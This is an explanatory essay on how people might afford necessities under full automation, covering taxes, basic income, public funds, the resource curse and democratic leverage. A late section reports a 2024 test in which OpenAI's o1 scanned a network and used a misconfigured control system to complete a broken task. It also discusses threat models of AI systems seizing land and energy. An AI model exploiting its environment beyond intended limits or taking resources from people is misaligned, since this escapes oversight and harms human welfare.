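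Some people cite the decline of child labour as a precedent for living without wages. Children on traditional farms often began helping at five because their families needed their labour. As machines made families richer, parents sent their children to school instead, and governments banned most child labour. Public social spending in developed countries has also grown, from less than 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent today. But other people's wages paid for much of this, and full automation would remove those wages. Children lived on their parents' earnings, and pensions come largely from taxes on people who work.

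Barnett and colleagues also compare humanity's future with Qatar, with people as the citizens and machines as the migrant workers. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of Qatar's workforce, but most welfare benefits go only to citizens. The minimum pension there is worth more than $5,700 a month. Qataris live well because their state owns a great deal of natural gas and shares the income with them. A person with no such claim on what machines produce would be more like a migrant who had lost their job.

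Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying that amount to about 270 million adults would cost some $40 trillion, or 13 per cent of an economy ten times the size of today's. Output would be large enough to cover the payments, but tax revenue might not grow in proportion to it.

They accept that people who own almost nothing when automation arrives might "perhaps even starve", but think this risk is quite small for citizens of rich democracies, whose governments they expect to keep paying. The three have a financial interest in people welcoming automation because they run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company.

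### Who owns the capital?

The poorer half of the world's adults own 2 per cent of its wealth, and the richest tenth own three quarters, according to the World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality*. Adults in the poorer half own about €6,500 each on average, according to Bloomberg Government's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). At a return of 5 per cent, that would provide €325 a year, less than €1 a day.

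Ownership is also very unequal within rich regions. In North America and Oceania, the average person in the richest tenth owns more than 520 times as much as the average person in the poorer half. In Europe the figure is nearly 200. The poorer half therefore own less than 1 per cent of all wealth in North America and Oceania, and at most about 2.5 per cent in Europe.

Small holdings might still be enough if automation made them much more profitable. If necessities cost 15,000 a year and investments return 5 per cent, a person needs 300,000 to live on the returns. If the same assets later earn ten times as much, someone who starts with 30,000 can live on them. If necessities also become five times as expensive, that person needs to start with 150,000. Someone with no assets receives no investment income in any of these cases.

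*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42 per cent held no shares. Homes and other property make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little value from automation, since it does not help anyone build or run machines. A house still protects its owner from rising rents, but the owner also has to pay for food, energy and property taxes.

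Trammell and Patel think inequality would then keep growing. In the past, when the rich saved more, the effect on inequality was partly self-correcting. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as owners bought more tools, each tool earned less and the workers who used them earned more. If robots can use the hammers, owners can keep adding robots and hammers without needing more workers. Rich people also tend to save more, and they can invest in private companies that most people can't buy into. These companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

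Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person receives all of it. The US figure for income before redistribution is 0.42. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise it to about 0.95, far above the highest national figure on record, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

This argument is about shares of income, and a smaller share does not by itself leave anyone short of necessities. A fortune that grows by 5 per cent a year falls far behind one that grows by 8 per cent, but after 50 years it is still 11 times its original size. In his reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht also points out that the argument combines many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

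### How much would a guaranteed minimum cost?

Paying all 8.2 billion people on Earth $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would cost about $9 trillion a year. These are "international dollars" at 2021 prices, each of which buys what one dollar bought in the United States that year, according to Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)*. World output in 2021 was $152.4 trillion in the same units, according to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, so the payments would have taken 5.9 per cent of it. The share would be slightly lower today because output has grown.

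FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives a total of $118 trillion for 2025, with each country's output converted to dollars at market exchange rates. Dividing $9 trillion by that total gives 7.6 per cent, which is too high because a dollar changed into local currency usually buys more in a poor country than in America.

The share changes with the economy in a simple way:

share of output needed = present share × rise in the cost of necessities ÷ growth in output

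| | $3 a day each | $10 a day each |
|---|---|---|
| Output as in 2021 | 5.9% | 20% |
| Output ten times as large, necessities at the same prices | 0.6% | 2% |
| Output ten times as large, necessities ten times dearer | 5.9% | 20% |
| Output ten times as large, necessities fifty times dearer | 29% | 98% |

A tenfold expansion therefore makes the guarantee almost trivial to afford if prices stay the same, but no easier to afford than today if necessities become ten times more expensive. The $3 line is also very low. It might cover simple food and shelter in a poor country, but not rent in a rich one.

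These are gross costs, before people with other income pay some of the money back in tax. A payment that only topped up low incomes would cost less, but most people would need support if wages collapsed, so checking who qualified would save little. For this reason, *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) favours a basic income for everyone, with no work requirement, as labour loses its value.

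### Which taxes could pay for it?

Governments now rely heavily on taxing people's pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that such a tax could raise:

maximum revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + e × labour share)

e is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises by 1 per cent. If e is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when labour receives 60 per cent of output, 9.5 per cent when labour receives 10 per cent, and just under 1 per cent when labour receives 1 per cent. Even in an economy ten times as large, this last amount would equal only about a tenth of today's output. All US taxes now raise about a quarter of US output.

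Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation towards spending as labour's share of income falls. A tax on spending reaches income from every source without making saving less attractive. Suppose someone can spend 100 now, or invest it and spend 200 later. With a constant 50 per cent tax added to prices, they can buy goods worth 67 before tax now or 133 later, so waiting still doubles what they can buy. If the government instead takes half of investment income, they can spend 100 now or only 150 later.

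A tax on spending also raises the price of necessities, so its effect on poor people depends on how the government uses the money. Suppose people spend 40,000 each on average before tax, and necessities cost 15,000. A 50 per cent tax raises 20,000 a person, which the government shares out equally. Necessities now cost 22,500, so someone with no other income has an affordability ratio of 0.89. The tax would have to be 60 per cent to raise that ratio to 1.

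Taxing people's spending would raise little if AI systems came to use most of what they produced. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems' capital each year, which they compare to harvesting because taking too much now leaves less to take later. In the simplest version of their model, the best rate is about 4 per cent, the rate at which people are usually thought to discount the future. At that rate, capital that would have grown by 20 per cent a year grows by about 15 per cent. If people are less willing to wait for future gains, the best rate rises to 11 per cent. Neither rate guarantees that the revenue will cover everyone's necessities, because the model does not include a minimum.

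Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. Brookings, which published *Public finance in the age of AI*, says Anthropic had no input into the paper.

Land is attractive to tax because its owners can't produce less of it or move it abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if the gains from automation go to landowners, a government could tax those gains and compensate workers without discouraging production. A land tax also raises more money when land becomes more expensive.

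In the earlier example of a 100-fold expansion with tenfold better technology, the worker earned 379 but needed 3,810 for necessities, nearly all of it for land. Land rent in that economy averages 6,310 a person. Taxing this rent at 54 per cent and sharing the revenue equally would give the worker about 3,430, just enough to bring their affordability ratio back to 1.

A land tax can't raise much until land becomes scarce. Natural resources earn at most about 5 per cent of world income, according to Trammell and Patel. Even a tax that took all of that income would not have covered $3 a day for everyone in 2021.

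Companies can respond to a tax on computing hardware by building less of it or building it elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer to tax the AI services that people buy, and would reserve the hardware tax mainly for an economy where machines use most of the output. They consider taxes only as a way to raise money, but a hardware tax could also slow the rise in energy and land prices by reducing demand from data centres.

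Capital could leave a high-tax country much faster in an automated economy. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5 per cent return, the lower-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100 per cent return, this would take a year. They therefore think a tax on capital would need agreement among many countries.

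Public support could be hardest to finance in the first years. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI competes with some workers while others build AI or do jobs it can't replace. The competing workers' wages fall before output has grown much. The tax needed to keep them at their old level of consumption rises at first, then falls as AI makes the economy richer. If one company controls AI, taxing its profits alone does not raise enough at the start. Sharing the gains equally is harder, because the tax must keep rising as AI improves.

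Korinek and Stiglitz compare this kind of compensation to an insurance payout. If people could have insured themselves before they knew whether they would gain or lose from AI, the winners would now be paying the losers. Nobody could buy that insurance, so governments have to provide it through taxes. They add that some losers may get no compensation if raising and distributing the money costs too much.

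### Cash, shares or the goods themselves?

A fixed cash payment replaces lost wages, but it buys less when prices rise. A payment of 20,000 a year covers necessities that cost 15,000, but only two thirds of them if their price doubles. The government can prevent this by linking the payment to the price of necessities, as long as its revenue keeps up with the larger payments.

Cash also can't add to the supply of things that are scarce. If 120 households want 100 homes and nobody can build more, giving every household an extra 1,000 a month raises rents and still leaves 20 without a home. Higher payments help more if people are competing with data centre operators for land or power, because people can then outbid the operators for some of it.

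Shares or a public investment fund would let people benefit when profits grow. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as insurance, because the returns stay modest if AI disappoints and rise if it transforms the economy. Norway's public fund, built from oil and gas revenue, is worth more than $300,000 per resident. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of it a year, or roughly $10,000 a person. A fund protects people from rising prices for necessities only if its assets gain at least as much value as those prices rise. A fund that owned land and power stations would gain value when these became scarce, but one that owned only software companies might not.

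People who own shares directly can also sell them in a crisis, as small farmers in Bengal sold their land. A family that had spent its capital could never rebuild it without wages. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to limit how much of their wealth people can spend each year. A public fund avoids this problem if citizens can't sell their part of it.

Song shows that giving everyone an equal amount of one asset can make access less equal. Suppose one person has 60 per cent of the land and 40 per cent of other purchasing power, and another has the reverse. If land and other purchasing power count equally, as in Song's earlier example, each person gets half the use of the land. If a reform splits the land equally but leaves other purchasing power alone, the first person's share of the use falls to 45 per cent. A land reform could therefore hurt farmers who own land but little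 else.

A government can also provide food, housing, energy or health care directly. In Song's model, people are at least as well off if the government spends the same amount on giving them cash instead, because they can buy the same goods or choose others. But direct provision is the cheapest way to ensure that everyone gets a set amount of something. In one simulation, the person with the least consumes 2 units of a good when people receive cash and 5 when the government provides it. Direct provision reduces people's well-being somewhat because they would have preferred to spend part of the money on other things.

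Real public services restrict choice in similar ways. A family might get a flat in a town where it has no relatives, or food that it can't eat. The promise of a minimum also depends on the government's ability to obtain the goods. If the government buys food at market prices, its bill rises with those prices. It would be safer if it owned farmland and power stations, or had long-term contracts at agreed prices.

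| Policy | If wages disappear | If necessities become much dearer | If suppliers stop serving people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cash payment | Replaces income | Loses value | Little help |
| Cash linked to the price of necessities | Replaces income | Keeps its value while revenue and supply keep up | Little help |
| Shares or a public fund | Pays more if profits rise | Helps if the assets gain as much as prices | Little help unless the fund controls suppliers |
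| Land tax shared equally | Pays little until land is scarce | Pays more as land becomes dearer | No help |
| Compute tax | Raises money but may slow investment | May slow the rise by reducing machine demand | Little help |
| Direct provision | Covers only the goods provided | The government bears the higher cost | Helps if the government has its own capacity |

### Countries that own little of the AI industry

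A country needs something to tax before it can support its people. For the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and know-how made their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end this catch-up. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. According to the World Inequality Report, average wealth in sub-Saharan Africa is 20 per cent of the world average, and in North America and Oceania it is 338 per cent.

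In a country that produces $1,500 per person each year in international dollars, paying everyone $3 a day would take 73 per cent of output, which no government could raise in tax. Taxes on AI companies' profits would mostly go to the countries where the companies or their data centres are. The poor country could tax AI services sold to its residents, but those residents would probably pay much of the tax through higher prices.

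Minerals or good sites for solar farms would help some countries. But Trammell and Patel point out that even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would receive only about 5 per cent of world income from them. Foreigners also own a large share of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

Other countries could easily afford to help. Paying $3 a day to all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa would cost about $1.4 trillion a year, or 0.9 per cent of world output in 2021. If world output grew tenfold and prices stayed the same, the payments would cost less than 0.1 per cent of it. But rich countries now give only about 0.3 per cent of their national income in aid to the whole world. Trammell and Patel consider a global tax on capital very hard to achieve, and call redistribution between countries "even more utopian".

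Poorer countries could instead use their own public funds to buy shares in AI companies while their people still earn wages. These countries have little wealth to invest, and many of the fastest-growing companies aren't publicly traded. But as owners, they would be entitled to any dividends. Foreign aid is closer to what Sen calls charity, because a person in Malawi who lives on payments from the US government can't vote in American elections or go to court if the money stops.

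## Would people keep the power to defend their claims on resources?

Property and public support give people an income only while somebody enforces their claims. A landlord can collect rent because a court will order the tenant to pay and the police will carry out the order. Officials keep sending pensions because they could lose a lawsuit or an election if they stopped.

If a new government paid only part of the income that the law still promised, and no court intervened, some people could no longer afford necessities. People can resist such a cut today partly because their government needs them, much as workers can bargain when an employer needs them, but AI could end the government's need for them.

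### Why governments need their people

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European rulers became more responsive to their subjects because they needed money and soldiers for war. Kulveit and colleagues draw on his work to argue that modern states serve their citizens because governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Governments have a reason to build schools if they want skilled workers, and to give soldiers political rights if they want them to fight willingly. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, near the end of the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam.

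Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Most citizens pay their taxes without anyone forcing them, and no government could easily force them all. Even a dictator relies on police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours.

AI could reduce each kind of dependence. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on pay. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they began. Governments might also use AI to write laws and decide cases, until the law became too complicated for people to use without AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between countries to speed this up, because a state that kept people in these roles might fall behind one that replaced them.

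Public income support could replace lost wages but weaken citizens' position further. A government funded by taxes on workers depends on their productivity and cooperation. If it instead taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the government, which can threaten to stop the payments.

Some evidence suggests that people can keep their influence without being useful as workers or soldiers. Many European democracies ended conscription after the Cold War, and their citizens kept the vote. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet governments spend a great deal on their pensions and health care. Retired people vote in large numbers, and younger workers support this spending partly because they expect to retire too. But retired people have always lived alongside workers whom governments needed, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if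 governments needed almost nobody.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare income from AI to income from oil. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. Once AI can replace workers, spending on schools or health care no longer brings in more tax. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of interest in people's welfare the "intelligence curse".

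The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Many explanations start from the government's income, since a state that sells oil has less need to educate its people or tax them. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on companies averaged only 11.5 per cent of revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest that if AI companies came to provide as large a share of a government's revenue as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia, the curse would be taking hold.

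Oil states have varied widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small group around the president kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, down from 263.

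Eibl and Hertog think that autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power in the middle of a rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people in an automated economy. A ruler who shares money out of fear can stop once the danger has passed, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might prevent a revolt from starting.

Drago and Laine also expect AI to free governments from their people more completely than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs officials, soldiers and some workers. They cite an older example of how technology changes whom rulers need. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could get bronze weapons dominated. Iron made it possible to arm large numbers of men, and power and wealth became more widely shared, a change that armies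 of machines could reverse.

The comparison with oil has limits. An oil state has to import much of what its people need, while an AI-rich state could have machines make it, so caring for people would cost less. Unlike oil fields, data centres and AI companies can move abroad, which would make it harder for a government to control the income from them. Many of the countries where AI companies are based were also democracies long before the companies existed.

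### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross reported that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those rich in oil tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Haber and Menaldo, challenged findings like his. Comparisons between countries can mislead because the countries differ in many ways besides oil. Bad government may also cause a country to depend on oil by making its other industries fail. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil or minerals held back democracy.

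Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the relationship between oil and democracy depends on the period. Much of the data comes from a time when few countries produced much oil. No country produced $100 worth of oil a person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did by 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above and below that level became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries below it became democracies at more than twice the rate of those above it. With a threshold of $500 a person, the rate was five times as high.

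Haber and Menaldo also pointed out that most of the 53 resource-rich countries they examined became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil became more democratic too, and did so faster. Oil may therefore have slowed the move toward democracy even in countries that became more democratic, so researchers need to compare them with similar countries without oil.

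Andersen and Ross think the change happened because governments began to receive the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, many governments seized the companies' local assets or negotiated better terms. Rulers could then use the money to cut taxes and reward supporters.

If AI works the same way, a government that owned or heavily taxed the AI industry might depend less on its citizens, even if it raised the money to support them. If companies kept the profits instead, the government would still need other taxpayers, but the companies would have enormous sums to spend on influencing it.

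The evidence is much stronger that oil helps autocrats survive than that it destroys established democracies. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, but that the relationship varied with region and with countries' institutions. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a resource curse when they did not account for whether a country already had institutions that promote democracy. Drago and Laine report that *Oil discoveries and democracy*, by Masi and Ricciuti, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided the damage.

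Norway is the best-known example of a country that avoided the resource curse. When it discovered oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an active press. Guyana began producing oil in 2019. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally changed politics there in the way the curse predicts, though a few years is a short test.

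A democracy made rich by AI would start out more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. But the Norwegian state still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work and staff its police and army. Norway shows that good institutions can handle a large windfall while the government needs its people, but no country has tested whether such institutions would survive if the government no longer needed its people.

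### Do democracies prevent famine?

Amartya Sen has argued since the early 1980s that no major famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early, opposition parties use the reports to criticise the government, and ministers act because they want to be re-elected. India has had no famine on the scale of the 1943 Bengal famine since it became independent in 1947. When drought ruined harvests in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government gave paid work to several million people, who could then buy food. In China, tens of millions died in the famine that began in 1958, when the press could not report it and no opposition party could challenge the policies that caused it.

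Sen points out that famine rarely threatens more than a tenth of a country's people, so the victims can't win an election unless other voters care about them. In an automated economy, the people in danger of losing access to necessities might be a majority, which would give them far more power at the polls. Preventing famine is also cheap, because the people at risk are poor and together receive only a few per cent of national income. Supporting a majority without wages would take a larger share of output, unless the economy grew much faster than the cost of necessities.

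The claim that functioning democracies don't have famines depends on how "famine" and "functioning democracy" are defined. Critics point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Defenders reply that these democracies were weak or that the crises were too small to count. But if every failure is taken as proof that a democracy was not functioning, no evidence could disprove the claim. Democracies also tend to be richer than dictatorships, which by itself makes famine less likely.

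Sen acknowledges that democracy has done much less to reduce chronic hunger than to prevent famine. India avoided famine for decades, but much of its population remained undernourished because slow deprivation is less dramatic and seldom brings down a government. If AI made rents and energy bills rise by a few per cent a year, voters might likewise tolerate each increase, although together the increases eventually pushed many of them below a ratio of 1.

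### Votes, courts and loyal machines

People in democracies already have votes, courts and some property, so they would lose the power to defend their claims only if someone took these away or made them useless. While employers and armies still need them, voters could write a right to necessities into the constitution, or give every citizen a share in a public fund that politicians can't easily raid. These protections would last only if elections still decided who controlled the police and army, and officials still obeyed the courts.

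AI could help people defend their claims. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed designing AI agents to follow the law. Human soldiers sometimes obey illegal orders, so a security force of machines that refused orders to arrest voters or ignore a court might protect democracy better than people do. But somebody would have to check the machines' design and prevent a future government from changing it.

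People can also lose power while elections continue. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country where politicians still pass laws but rely on AI systems to recommend them, draft them and explain what they mean. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Voters would then need independent information about what their government was doing, as well as the right to vote.

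Drago and Laine suggest giving everyone an AI system that is loyal to its user. Such a system could read a thousand-page bill, notice that a benefit had stopped, and take the case to court at almost no cost. It could also help people organise. Ten million people who each paid 10 a year would have 100 million to spend on lawyers, research and campaigns.

A tenant with a good AI lawyer might win a clear case against a landlord with a thousand times as much computing power, because the judge has to follow the law. The AI would help the tenant much less in an auction or a lobbying campaign, where the side with more money usually has the advantage. People would also need to be sure that the company running their AI could not secretly make it serve someone else or switch it off. Good representation also doesn't replace lost leverage, because even a perfectly organised strike achieves nothing if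 nobody needs the strikers' work.

### Would the owners of AI protect everyone's property?

The owners of AI companies need courts, contracts and share registers too. A government that can seize a pensioner's flat can also seize a data centre, so rich owners have a reason to oppose both. If an owner supports taking property from poorer people, a more powerful owner might later use the same precedent against them.

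In the past, the law has protected some owners and not others. The Highland landlords had secure titles, while the courts ignored their tenants' customary claims. Under apartheid, white South Africans could rely on property law, while the state forced Black South Africans off land they owned. Ordinary people are safer if they hold the same kinds of assets as the rich, under the same rules, because it is then harder to rob one group without threatening the other. Shares in a widely held fund would therefore protect them better than a special account that only poor people have.

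This protection is much weaker for public benefits. Owners of AI have no obvious reason to defend a basic income that their own taxes pay for, and could gain by abolishing it. The protection also does nothing for people without property, and it does not stop a tenant's rent from rising.

Those who control AI might pay for everyone's necessities because it would cost them so little. If output grew tenfold and prices stayed the same, giving everyone $3 a day would take only 0.6 per cent of output. Even mild generosity, or a wish to avoid unrest, could then be enough. Supporters of this view can point to charities and welfare states, which already help many people who offer nothing in return.

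Even if supporting everyone cost little, it would happen only if whoever controls the money wanted to pay for it or had to. In Equatorial Guinea, giving everyone $3 a day would have taken roughly a seventh of the country's resource income, but most people remained very poor. The cost would also stay low only if necessities stayed cheap, which is less likely if machines compete with people for land.

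### What if AI systems controlled the resources?

So far, some people have still controlled the machines, even if most have not. AI systems might instead come to hold land, energy and factories and use them for their own aims. Some people who want AI to advance quickly argue that this would be harmless, because the solar system is so large that very powerful AI systems would not need the Earth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He imagines AI systems surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. If they left a gap so that sunlight could still reach the Earth, they would lose only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of their energy. Bernard Arnault, one of the world's richest people, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same fraction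 of his fortune was $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but he won't do it without some reason to. Yudkowsky argues that AI systems would also need a reason to leave the gap, however little energy they would lose.

Acting at random would not help people either. Someone who gave away $77 at a time would run out of money after about 2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend it on.

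Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems would settle for a modest amount of energy, because companies profit from persistent systems. If a company built an AI that stopped seeking more energy once it had one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Even a lazy system might build a more active one to do its work. If many systems existed, only one would have to keep expanding to use up the sunlight.

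He cites a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model as an early sign of such persistence. The model had to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text, but the program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that revealed the text. The test shows persistence in a task that people had set, but not that a model would pursue aims of its own or that those aims would require unlimited energy.

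### Could trade, law or a little concern protect people?

Because of comparative advantage, AI systems could gain by trading with people even if they were better at everything. But this protects people only if trading with them is more profitable than taking what they have. Suppose people on a plot of land supply AI systems with goods worth 100 a year, and machines on the same land could produce 10,000. Trading is better for the AI systems than leaving the people alone, but taking the land is better still unless it costs more than 9,900 a year. MIRI notes that comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but often took their land because it was worth more to them than the trade.

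Trade would therefore protect people as long as using force took a lot of resources or people had something that AI systems could not get elsewhere. Early AI systems would need people to run chip factories and power stations. Full automation would end that dependence and could leave people unprotected unless they had first gained some other kind of power.

Law can discourage AI systems from taking people's resources. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose "algorithmic corporations", which AI systems would run but identifiable people would own. Each corporation could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A digital certificate would show which corporation had taken an action, so a court could punish the right one. The AI systems would need their corporation's money and computing power to pursue their aims, so they would have a reason to avoid having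 to pay damages even if they didn't care about the law.

In a simple model, a system that responds only to incentives obeys the law when

chance that a court enforces a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the law

Suppose a corporation has assets of 1 million and would gain 200,000 by draining a town's water supply. If it has an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty must exceed 400,000 to deter it. If it would gain 800,000, no fine can deter it, because its expected loss is at most 500,000, half of its assets. Stricter monitoring would help, or a court might hold the human owners liable as well.

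The scheme also needs courts that AI systems can't overpower or corrupt. The systems might support such courts to keep rival systems from taking their computing power, but they could also agree on rules that protected only one another. Even a fair court would usually let an algorithmic corporation outbid a farmer for farmland, so the law might prevent theft without keeping food affordable.

AI systems might also care about people a little. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a small amount of concern could lead them to spare humanity. How much they would spend depends on how they valued extra resources. If each doubling of the resources for any aim counted equally, a system would divide its resources in proportion to the weight of each aim:

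share spent on people = weight of people's welfare ÷ total weight of all aims

A weight of one in a billion would then be more than twice what is needed to leave sunlight for the Earth. Supplying 8 billion human bodies with energy would take far less, about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. But if a system valued every extra unit of energy as much as the last, it would put everything into its most important aim, and people would get nothing.

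Even a system that cared about preserving people might keep them in conditions they would never choose, or keep only a few alive as specimens. Sparing the Earth could also require AI systems to give up more than sunlight, since systems that started here would have to limit their waste heat and protect farmland during their fastest growth. Yudkowsky agrees that a system that cared about people could easily provide for them, but he doesn't believe developers know how to build one. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what aims AI systems would end up with, and no one has yet observed a system powerful enough to settle it.

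The arguments about markets and governments do not depend on those aims. An AI system that faithfully serves its operator will still help a landlord raise the rent or a dictator put down a protest. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society could drift away from people's interests even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Building obedient systems would therefore resolve Yudkowsky's worry but not settle whom they obeyed. Votes and property rights could help decide that, but they would have little force against a system that could ignore courts and gained nothing by obeying them.
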